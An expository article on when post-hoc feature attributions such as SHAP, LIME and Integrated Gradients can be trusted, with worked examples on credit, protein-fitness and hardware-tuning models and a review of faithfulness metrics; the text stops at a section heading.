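# Explaining black-box models on tabular and protein-fitness data: when post-hoc attribution methods are trustworthy

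## What is a post-hoc attribution, and what kinds of model does it explain?

A post-hoc attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, measuring each feature's contribution to a single prediction of a trained model. "Post hoc" means the explanation comes after training and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 30% risk of default for one loan applicant, while the average applicant gets 10%. An attribution divides the difference of 20 percentage points among the model's inputs. It might assign +15 to the applicant's debts, +8 to a short credit history and −3 to a good income. The same method works for a model that predicts how brightly a mutated protein will glow, with mutations as the inputs.

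A simple model, such as a linear regression with five coefficients, doesn't need a post-hoc attribution because its coefficients can be read directly. A neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees can't be read this way, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a second, simpler model. Its input is a list of ones and zeros marking which features are present, and its output is a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature present. Those fixed amounts are the attribution. Six methods then in use share this additive form and differ only in how they calculate the amounts.

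Some of these methods need only the model's outputs. They treat the model as a black box, a trained predictor f that an investigator can query but not inspect. A query is one evaluation of f on an input. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) defines the setting so that the investigator can choose any input, even one that doesn't resemble the training data. An auditor who can send made-up applications to a lender's scoring system and read the scores has query access. The lender's engineers can also open the file that holds the model, and some methods require this access. TreeSHAP, for example, computes attributions for tree ensembles by reading the splits in the trees.

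An attribution is local, meaning it concerns one applicant or one protein, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. People often compute many attributions to get a global explanation. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024) note in *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* that biologists tend to explain thousands of sequences in a dataset, hoping to learn about the underlying biology. Another way to get a global explanation is to fit a surrogate, a simpler function that reproduces the whole model's outputs, and work with that.

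### The SHAP value

The most important attribution here is the SHAP value, short for Shapley additive explanation. In the early 1950s, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among cooperating players when each player's usefulness depends on who else is playing. SHAP applies his solution to models, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

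Shapley's solution requires a payoff for every possible team, including the full one. For a model, the value function v gives these payoffs. To compute v(S), one fixes the features in the set S at their values in the input being explained, draws the remaining features from a background distribution (often a sample of the training data, though the choice matters), and averages the model's outputs. The value of v is the model's average output over the background when no features are fixed, and the prediction itself when all of them are.

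For a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, and it has a simple meaning: if one puts the n features in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i. So the SHAP value is the average amount by which the output moves when feature i takes its actual value, if one fills in the features one at a time in random order. With three features the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets that hold one other feature, and 1/3 for the set that holds both.

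The SHAP values for a prediction sum to that prediction minus the average prediction, a property called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. This is a weak requirement on its own, because assigning the whole difference to the first column of the table also satisfies it. SHAP values are also linear. If a model is the sum of two simpler models, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in those two models, and doubling a model's output doubles every SHAP value. An analyst who can split a complicated model into a sum of simpler ones can therefore explain each one separately and add up the results.

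Shapley proved that only one rule has both properties, gives interchangeable players equal shares, and gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff. Sarpong and Commey (2026) retrace the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Any value function is a weighted sum of elementary games, in each of which the payoff is 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get nothing and those inside must split the payoff equally. Linearity then determines the shares in every other game. The theorem takes v as given, so two analysts who define v differently can get different SHAP values for the same prediction.

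### A worked example

Take a model with two binary features:

f(x₁, x₂) = −(−1)^x₁ + 2(−1)^(x₁+x₂)

The factor (−1)^x₁ is +1 when x₁ is 0 and −1 when x₁ is 1, and (−1)^(x₁+x₂) is +1 when the two features are equal and −1 when they differ. The weights −1 and 2 are the model's Fourier coefficients, which are its weights when it is written as a sum of alternating terms like these. The four possible outputs are f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = −3, f(1,0) = −1 and f(1,1) = 3.

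The prediction to explain is f(0,0), against a uniform background in which all four inputs are equally likely. The value function has four entries:

| Features held at 0 | Inputs in the average | v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | all four | (1 − 3 − 1 + 3)/4 = 0 |
| x₁ | (0,0) and (0,1) | (1 − 3)/2 = −1 |
| x₂ | (0,0) and (1,0) | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |
| both | (0,0) | 1 |

With two features there are two possible orders, each with weight 1/2. Adding x₁ first moves the average from 0 to −1, and adding it second moves the average from 0 to 1, so its SHAP value is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. For x₂ the moves are from 0 to 0 and from −1 to 1, so its SHAP value is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The two values sum to 1, which equals f(0,0) minus the mean (0) and so satisfies completeness.

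x₁ has a SHAP value of zero at this input, even though it appears in both terms of the model and changing it from 0 to 1 would change the output from 1 to −1. SHAP values are linear, so a feature's value for the whole model is the sum of its values for each term. The first term gives x₁ a value of −1 and x₂ a value of 0. The second term contributes 2 at this input and 0 on average, and the two features split that difference equally, so each gets 1 and the two values for x₁ cancel. At the input (1,1), both values for x₁ are 1, so the SHAP values are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. A SHAP value of zero for one prediction is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the feature.

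### Four other methods

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes perturbed copies of the input, queries the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular choice of weights. It fits a linear function to v(S) by weighted regression, giving each set S the weight (n − 1) / [C(n,|S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n,|S|) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty set and the full set. If the regression covers every subset, its coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. In the worked example, the fit must satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = 1 and come as close as possible to φ₁ = −1 and φ₂ = 0. Least squares gives φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1, the same values as before. A model with 80 features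 has 2⁸⁰ subsets, so the software samples them, a little over 2,000 by default, and solves a new regression for each input it explains.

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as a feature increases from its current value. It takes little computation for a neural network, but it can be close to zero for an important feature if the model is flat at that point. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplying each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline. The resulting attributions sum to the difference between the model's predictions for the two inputs.

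Both gradient methods need a differentiable model and normally require access to its internals. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output jumps from one constant to another. Protein sequences are also difficult to handle because amino acids are discrete, with no intermediate values between them. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) reports that researchers usually address this by applying Integrated Gradients to the continuous vectors that a network uses internally to represent the amino acids.

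### Tables, proteins and one-hot encoding

In a table, each row is a case (a borrower, a patient, a machine configuration) and each column is a feature. Some features are numeric, such as income, and others are categorical, such as type of housing. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which can be written as a string over a 20-letter alphabet. Experimenters make many variants of a protein and measure some property of each. These measurements cover part of the protein's fitness landscape, the map from every variant to the measured property. There are usually too many variants to measure them all, so researchers train models on the measured ones to predict the rest.

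KernelSHAP can use a table as it is, but methods that exploit a model's sparsity work most simply on binary inputs, which one-hot encoding produces. A categorical column with three values, say "owns", "rents" and "other", becomes three columns of zeros and ones, and a tenant's row has 0, 1, 0 in them. For a numeric column such as income, Gorji and colleagues first divide the values into quantiles and treat each band as a category, which makes all incomes within a band identical. A protein site with 20 possible amino acids becomes 20 columns, one of which holds a 1. The attribution then has 20 entries for that site, one per amino acid. Tsui and colleagues avoid this by keeping each site as a single feature with 20 possible values.

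The effect of one mutation usually depends on which others are present, a phenomenon called epistasis. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* (Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan, 2019) gives an example from a fluorescent protein. In a blue variant with a brightness of 0.85, the mutation Y197R, which replaces the tyrosine (Y) at position 197 with arginine (R), cuts the brightness by 0.57 to 0.28. If the protein already carries a second mutation, F143S, Y197R instead raises the brightness by 0.49 and turns the glow red. The difference between the two effects, 1.06, is the pairwise epistasis. When a third mutation, V45A, is present, the pairwise epistasis shrinks to −0.01, a three-way interaction of −1.07.

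The effect of Y197R on brightness therefore depends on which other mutations are present. Similarly, in the worked example, switching x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2 when x₂ is 0 and raises it by 6 when x₂ is 1. SHAP averages these context-dependent effects into one value per feature, which hides more of the variation when interactions are stronger.

### Four datasets

Gorji and colleagues tested their method on models of four datasets, three of proteins and one of computer hardware.

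| Dataset | Binary features | What one feature records | What the model predicts | Type of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entacmaea | 13 | which of two amino acids sits at a position | brightness | neural network, three hidden layers |
| GB1 | 80 | whether a given amino acid sits at a given site (4 sites × 20) | stability and binding, as one number | random forest |
| avGFP | 236 | whether a site carries any mutation | brightness | boosted decision trees |
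| SGEMM | 40 | whether a tuning setting has a given value (14 settings) | running time | neural network, three hidden layers |

The Entacmaea data come from Poelwijk and colleagues, who studied two engineered descendants of a sea anemone's fluorescent protein, one bright blue and one deep red. The two proteins differ at 13 positions, and the experimenters built and measured all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. Both parents glow brightly, but many of the intermediates do not. The measured brightness combines the red and blue channels, so a model of it predicts how strongly a variant glows but not its colour. The experimenters also rescaled the raw readings so that the effects of mutations acting independently would add up. The dataset is unusually valuable because it is complete, and 13 features are few enough to compute SHAP values by brute force from the formula for comparison.

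GB1 is a small domain of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) varied four of GB1's 56 sites (39, 40, 41 and 54) through all 20 amino acids, which gives 160,000 variants. "Fitness" here combines how much of the protein folds properly with how tightly it binds an antibody fragment. They measured it by counting each variant's sequences before and after a round of selection, scaled so that the natural protein scores 1, and they do not claim that it measures the fitness of a bacterium. Only 2.4% of the variants were fitter than the natural protein. According to the review *How far can you go?*, the best variant was nearly nine times fitter and differed from the natural protein at all four sites.

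Two features of the GB1 data affect how well results on it generalize. First, Wu and colleagues chose the four sites for their interactions. These sites contain 12 of the protein's 20 strongest positive pairwise interactions, so epistasis should be more prominent here than at four sites picked at random. Second, 10,639 of the 160,000 fitness values were imputed because the sequencing counts for those variants were too low. The experimenters used a regression that allowed only single-site effects, pairwise interactions, and three-way interactions among sites 39, 41 and 54, so the imputed part of the landscape is simple by construction.

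The GB1 encoding also allows many inputs that correspond to no protein. Its 80 binary columns have about 10²⁴ possible combinations, and only 160,000 of these have exactly one amino acid at each site. The trained model still returns a number for any of the others.

The avGFP data cover variants of a jellyfish's green fluorescent protein, with random mutations across 236 sites. The encoding records that a site has changed but not what the new amino acid is, so a model trained on the encoded data cannot distinguish a harmless substitution from a harmful one at the same site, and neither can an attribution computed from that model. Gorji and colleagues count 54,024 distinct sequences before encoding and 49,089 distinct inputs after it. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues, 2021) uses the same encoding but reports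 51,715 protein sequences, a difference that matters little here.

SGEMM, the only tabular dataset of the four, is named after a standard routine for multiplying matrices. Each row lists 14 categorical settings for running the routine on a graphics processor and the time the multiplication took. An engineer chooses these settings, whereas a borrower's income and debts tend to move together, and nobody can vary one in an experiment while holding the other fixed. Success on SGEMM is therefore only indirect evidence about credit or clinical models.

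## What can an attribution be faithful to?

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does, but this definition doesn't specify what the explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a list of attributions can be read as a prediction of how the output would change if each feature changed, as a ranking of the features, or as a shortlist of the ones that matter. The same list can be accurate under one reading and wrong under another.

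Take the loan applicant whose debts received +15 percentage points. At least four different claims could stand behind that number.

| Target | What "+15 for debts" claims | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defined quantity | 15 is the SHAP value of the debts, for a stated value function | an exact calculation that gives another number |
| The model's behaviour | anyone who has the attribution can predict the model's outputs for similar applicants | wrong predictions on new queries |
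| The user's question | for example, without the debts this applicant's predicted risk would be 15 points lower | a query with only the debts changed |
| The process behind the data | debts cause borrowers to default | evidence about borrowers |

We can test the claims in the first three rows by querying the model, but not the claim in the last row, because a model may predict defaults well from features that don't cause them.

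Authors often define faithfulness in terms of one of these targets. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models that explain their own answers, chooses the model's behaviour, so a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Most of the mathematics of SHAP concerns another target, the defined quantity.

### Meeting one target and missing another

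Two models can have the same exact SHAP values at one input and behave differently at others. In the worked example, the model −(−1)^x₁ + 2(−1)^(x₁+x₂) had SHAP values of 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂ at the input (0,0). The simpler model (−1)^x₂ has the same prediction there, the same average output and the same SHAP values. At (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it returns −1, 1 and −1, while the original returns −3, −1 and 3. A reader can't tell from the attribution which model produced it, even though one of them ignores x₁.

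For tabular data, Shanklin and colleagues construct a loan refusal in which exact SHAP values would mislead the applicant. US lenders must give the principal reasons when they refuse credit, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by SHAP value, using an approved applicant's profile as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The SHAP values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give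 the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve can also miss relevant factors, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice.

The fluorescent proteins studied by Poelwijk and colleagues are a similar case. The mutation Y197R lowers the brightness of the blue variant by 0.57, but raises it by 0.49 if F143S is already present. Suppose a model reproduces the measurements exactly, and an analyst explains its prediction for the double mutant using the blue variant as the baseline. The SHAP value of Y197R is the average of the two changes, (−0.57 + 0.49)/2 = −0.04. This value is correct, but it makes the mutation look almost irrelevant, even though reversing Y197R in the double mutant would reduce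 brightness by 0.49.

Tsui and colleagues found a milder version of this in Tranception, a language model that predicts protein fitness. Across ten sites of green fluorescent protein, the amino acid proline tended to lower predicted fitness, which makes sense because its rigid backbone disrupts folded structure. But some of its interactions with lysine or asparagine at other sites were positive and offset part of the decrease.

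An average over contexts is still the right answer to some questions. *A Simple yet Effective DDG Predictor is An Unsupervised Antibody Optimizer* (2025) uses Shapley values to find mutations that tend to improve an antibody across many combinations of other mutations. That tendency is useful for deciding which mutations to explore, but it doesn't determine what a mutation will do to one particular antibody.

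### Four ways to remove a feature

The defined quantity isn't unique either, because v(S) depends on what replaces the features outside S. There are four common rules:

- A single baseline takes the missing values from one reference input, such as an average applicant or the natural protein.
- The interventional rule, also called marginal, takes them from rows of the data, whatever values the kept features have.
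- The conditional rule, also called observational, takes them only from rows that match the kept features, so v(S) is the expected output given those features.
- The uniform rule makes every possible value equally likely.

In an example adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two binary features are always equal in the data. In the original example, both values are equally common. Here, both features are 1 in only 20% of the rows, so that all four rules give different attributions. The prediction to explain is f(1,1) = 1.

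| Rule | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single baseline (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interventional | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The important column is v(x₂), where the conditional average is 1 because every data row with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1. The interventional rule gives 0.2 because it keeps x₂ at 1 but takes x₁ from all the rows. All four lines of the table give correct SHAP values.

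*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interventional value is an average of single-baseline values, one for each background row. In the example, the baseline (0,0) gives x₁ a value of 1 and the baseline (1,1) gives it 0. Weighting these values by 80% and 20% gives 0.8.

A single baseline makes attributions simple to compute, but choosing one is hard. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets an attribution of zero, so if the baseline is an average person, someone of average height gets zero for height, however heavily the model relies on it. With a baseline of all zeros, the result depends on what zero means in each column, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) demonstrates. For the model x₁x₂ at (1,1), Sarpong and Commey show that the baseline (0,0) gives each feature 1/2, while (1,0) gives 1 to x₂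 and 0 to x₁.

The conditional rule is hard to compute because it needs a distribution that nobody knows. One option in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) is to average the predictions over the matching rows, but this works poorly when columns have many distinct values. If the table records income to the dollar, the only match may be the applicant's own row, and the average is then just the applicant's prediction. Researchers therefore model the distribution, most recently with large networks pretrained on many tables, as in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Any error in the modeled distribution carries over into the attributions.

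Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, but their software approximated it with the interventional one. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional rule is the better definition, and they wrote partly to discourage others from trying to correct the approximation. KernelSHAP still uses the interventional rule by default. The two rules agree when the features are independent, which is rare in data about people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions on five risk datasets and found that none was best on every measure.

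### Impossible inputs

The interventional rule mixes the explained input with other rows, and some of the mixtures can't exist. In the example, when x₁ stays at 1, 80% of the inputs in the average are (1,0), which never occurs in the data. The original model ignores x₂, so this did no harm. If we change only the model's output at (1,0), from 1 to −1, its predictions for all real rows stay the same, but v(x₁) drops to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The SHAP values become 0 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂, so all the credit moves to x₂. The conditional values are both still 0.4.

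In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result for two features that are always equal. They consider functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero. One can change such a function's outputs at points away from the data so that it has the same interventional SHAP values as any other function in the class with the same prediction at the explained point, while keeping its outputs on a sample of real data unchanged. A dishonest lender could exploit this, but an honest one also faces a version of the problem, because training does little to constrain a model's outputs for feature combinations absent from the training data.

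Such combinations arise with real tables whenever one column determines another. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a refused loan applicant aged 35 in a table with columns for age and life stage. KernelSHAP made life stage the top feature, with a value of +0.2299. It calculated this by combining the applicant's data with other people's, including a 63-year-old's, and so queried the model about a 35-year-old whose life stage was "older". RelShap instead sets life stage to match age whenever it keeps age fixed. Life stage then gets a value of exactly zero, and age becomes the top feature. Both calculations covered every subset of features and every background row, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

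Lee and colleagues call the KernelSHAP result an artefact. That seems right for an applicant who wants to know which of their characteristics mattered. But if the trained model uses the life-stage column, editing only that cell can change the output, and an attribution of zero would not show this.

Protein models with one-hot inputs have the same problem. If the explained protein has alanine at a site and the background protein has valine, mixing their columns can produce a site with both amino acids or with neither. Treating the whole site as one feature avoids this, though the resulting sequence may still be unlike any in the training data.

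One response is to restrict the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Interventional SHAP values for an ordinary credit model would fail the second condition, because SHAP evaluates the model on rows that mix values from different applicants, and the model never trained on such rows.

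### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the two sides of this dispute their usual names, calling interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

The best argument for the interventional rule is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Only the entered numbers cause the output. Changing one of them doesn't change the others, so the others should keep their ordinary distribution. The rule needs no theory of how age, income and debt affect each other in the world, and it gives zero to any feature the model never uses. US credit rules also support it, since the reasons in a refusal notice must relate only to factors the lender actually scored, and a conditional attribution could cite a factor that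 played no part in the score.

Supporters of the conditional rule treat a feature as a piece of information. An observer who learns that x₂ = 1 can predict that the output will be 1, so they give x₂ credit for the prediction even though the model doesn't use it. The rule also never averages over impossible inputs if the distribution is estimated well. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports that some statisticians argue it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability.

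Crediting unused features can be useful in audits. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but the conditional rule still credited it because it correlates with the other features. An auditor could use the same effect to look for signs that a model can partly reconstruct a protected characteristic the lender removed from the table.

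Chen and colleagues also tested each rule on a problem that suits it. To test faithfulness to the model, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the site LendingClub, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with the average, in the order given by each rule's SHAP values. The interventional order reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. Algebra almost guarantees this result, because in a linear model the interventional value of feature i is its coefficient times its difference from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the mean replaces the feature. The test confirms that interventional values measure the effect of this replacement in a linear model, but it provides little evidence about non-linear models.

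One experiment on faithfulness to the data used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional rule also gives credit to the discarded genes. However, an Elastic Net regression, which keeps correlated genes together, spread the credit among them even with interventional values. Changing the model may therefore help a biologist as much as changing the attribution method.

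The disagreement is mostly about which target matters. The interventional rule is better for finding out what a lender's program does with its inputs, while the conditional rule suits questions about what information the features carry. Neither is enough to fully predict what would happen if an applicant paid off a loan, because that would also change the applicant's credit use and perhaps savings. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for these effects, but the analyst must first supply the causal relationships among the features.

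### Uniform and empirical backgrounds for proteins

The choice of background also affects protein models. SHAP zero, the method of Tsui and colleagues, uses the uniform rule and averages over all 20 amino acids at each missing site, because the way it samples the model assumes that every amino acid is equally likely. When they ran KernelSHAP on Tranception, they used an empirical background from real protein sequences, in which fewer than five amino acids dominated. KernelSHAP gave rare substitutions more negative values than SHAP zero did, but the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.97.

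A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose the usual amino acid at a site contributes 0 to fitness, each of the other 19 contributes −1, and the site doesn't interact with any other. The SHAP value of an amino acid at that site is then its contribution minus the site's average contribution over the background.

| Background | Average contribution | SHAP value, usual amino acid | SHAP value, rare substitution |
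| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | −0.95 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Usual amino acid in 90% of sequences | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

Changing the background lowers every value at the site by 0.85. A constant shift doesn't affect correlation, so the two columns of values for this site would correlate perfectly, but their interpretation changes a great deal. A value of −0.05 means the substitution is about as good as an amino acid picked at random, while −0.90 means it is much worse than the amino acid normally there.

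Tsui and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as biased here, which is true only if the target is the uniform average. For a biologist who wants to know how a mutation compares with natural sequences, the empirical background is more relevant. The uniform average also depends heavily on how the model extrapolates, because ten sites allow about 10¹³ sequences, few of which resemble natural proteins.

### Faithful but empty

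An explanation can agree perfectly with the model and still be useless. The simplest example, from Günther and colleagues, is an explanation that repeats the prediction. If a refused applicant asks why the model estimated a 30% risk of default, the answer "30%" is accurate, but it would be just as accurate for any other model that gave that applicant the same estimate.

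## Why is an explanation hard to validate?

A bank can't check an attribution the way it checks a default prediction. It eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but no dataset records how many percentage points of a trained model's estimate came from an applicant's debts. For a small model, an exact calculation can confirm a SHAP value, but even a correct value can mislead, as in the loan refusal above.

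People often validate an explanation by checking whether several attribution methods agree, or by asking an expert whether it seems plausible. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls such evidence circular. Several methods can share a mistake, and an expert who expects debts to matter will approve an explanation that includes them even if the model relied on something else.

Most tests therefore compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. The investigator changes the input, queries the model, and checks whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

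### The usual metrics

Each of these metrics needs a baseline or some other rule for changing features, just as SHAP does.

| Metric | Procedure | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | replace features with baseline values one after another, highest attribution first | the output falls quickly |
| Insertion | start from the baseline input and restore the features in the same order | the output rises quickly |
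| Comprehensiveness | replace the top k features together | a large fall |
| Sufficiency | keep the top k features and replace all the others | a small fall |
| Infidelity | make random changes, predict each output change from the attributions, and square the errors | a small average error |
| Faithfulness estimate | replace features one at a time and correlate the output falls with the attributions | a correlation near 1 |
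| Faithfulness correlation | do the same with random groups of features, adding up the attributions in each group | a correlation near 1 |

Infidelity has a precise formula. If I is the list of amounts subtracted from the features, and φ the list of attributions, it is the average over random I of

( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

The infidelity formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so it treats attributions as slopes, but SHAP values are not slopes. Suppose a model returns 2x₁, the applicant has x₁ = 4 and the average x₁ is 1. The SHAP value is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, but the attribution with the lowest infidelity is 2. An exact SHAP value can therefore score badly even on a linear model with one feature.

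Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which three metrics each pick a different winner. The input has four features, all equal to 1, and the baseline sets them to 0. The model's output is 20 when all four features are kept, and these are the other outputs the metrics need:

| Features kept | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
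| Output | 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

We can compare two explanations of this prediction. Explanation B gives the features attributions of 2, 4, 3 and 1, so its top two are features 2 and 3. Explanation C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its top two are features 3 and 4. To measure sufficiency, we keep only the top two. The output falls by 13 for B (from 20 to 7) and by 14 for C (from 20 to 6), so B is better because its fall is smaller. To measure comprehensiveness, we remove the top two. The output falls by 15 for B (from 20 to 5) and by 19 for C (from 20 to 1), so C is better because its fall is larger.

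A third explanation, A, lists exactly how far the output falls when each feature alone is replaced: 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example measures infidelity by changing one feature at a time, so A has zero error on that metric, but it ranks last on the other two.

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
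| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Interactions between features cause these reversals. If the output were a sum of separate contributions, the fall from removing the top two features and the fall from removing the others would add up to the output minus the baseline output. A low sufficiency score would then guarantee a high comprehensiveness score. Here the output minus the baseline is 20, but the two falls add up to 28 for B and 33 for C, because the two groups of features raise the output more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

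Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in a common form and find that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to query, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the metrics test different claims. If so, running more queries wouldn't make them agree. Sarpong and Commey recommend computing several metrics and reporting the disagreements. Readers could then see that a ranking is fragile, but someone would still have to decide which claim matters.

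The purpose of an explanation can help in choosing the baseline. A credit refusal notice is supposed to tell applicants where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers who proposed choosing reasons by SHAP value allowed such a baseline, but illustrated their procedure with a much stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. A test with that profile as the baseline measures how the applicant differs from an excellent borrower, which may not show where they fell short of approval.

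### What the metrics report on real tables

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 classification datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted tree ensemble, then explained up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly and up to five that all three misclassified.

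The researchers grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The averages reported here are for correctly classified cases in the largest group, which had F1 scores of 70–75%. Selectivity is a version of the deletion test, and average sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes after small changes to the input.

| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
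| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.45 | 0.500 | 1.110 |
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.488 | 0.134 |

The methods differ widely on the faithfulness estimate but barely on selectivity. Feature ablation's faithfulness score of 0.91 is not strong evidence for the method, because its attributions are nearly the same quantity the metric compares them with. Feature ablation measures how the output changes when single features are replaced, and the metric correlates attributions with output changes after features are replaced. Pereira and colleagues make this point and consider selectivity a fairer comparison. KernelSHAP's poor sensitivity may partly reflect the set-up, which allowed 200 samples per explanation for datasets that averaged 93 features and in one case had 1,776. With so few samples, two runs on the same input can differ noticeably.

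The same overlap between method and metric appears in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which covers models trained on relational databases. Its fidelity test removes columns in the same way as every method it compares except Mask Learning. The other methods got closely matching scores, and Mask Learning's were very different. The scores alone don't show whether Mask Learning describes the model worse or describes its response to a different kind of removal.

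*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion depends heavily on the baseline, the values that replace the removed features. Replacing features also creates impossible inputs, which are also a problem for interventional SHAP values. If the output falls after a deletion, the feature may have been important, or the model may be behaving erratically on an input unlike any in its training data.

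ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with impossible inputs by replacing the top-ranked features in the whole dataset and training a new model on what remains. If accuracy drops sharply, the ranking was good. Katakam applied it to five attribution methods on two public datasets, one of incomes and one of credit card defaults. The areas under the accuracy curves were all about 0.4 and differed by less than 0.01. On the income data, accuracy even rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5–10% of features were removed, under four of the five rankings. Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to other columns carrying similar information. ROAR is limited because it measures whether a new model needs a feature, while the explanation was about how the old model used it.

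### Planting the answer

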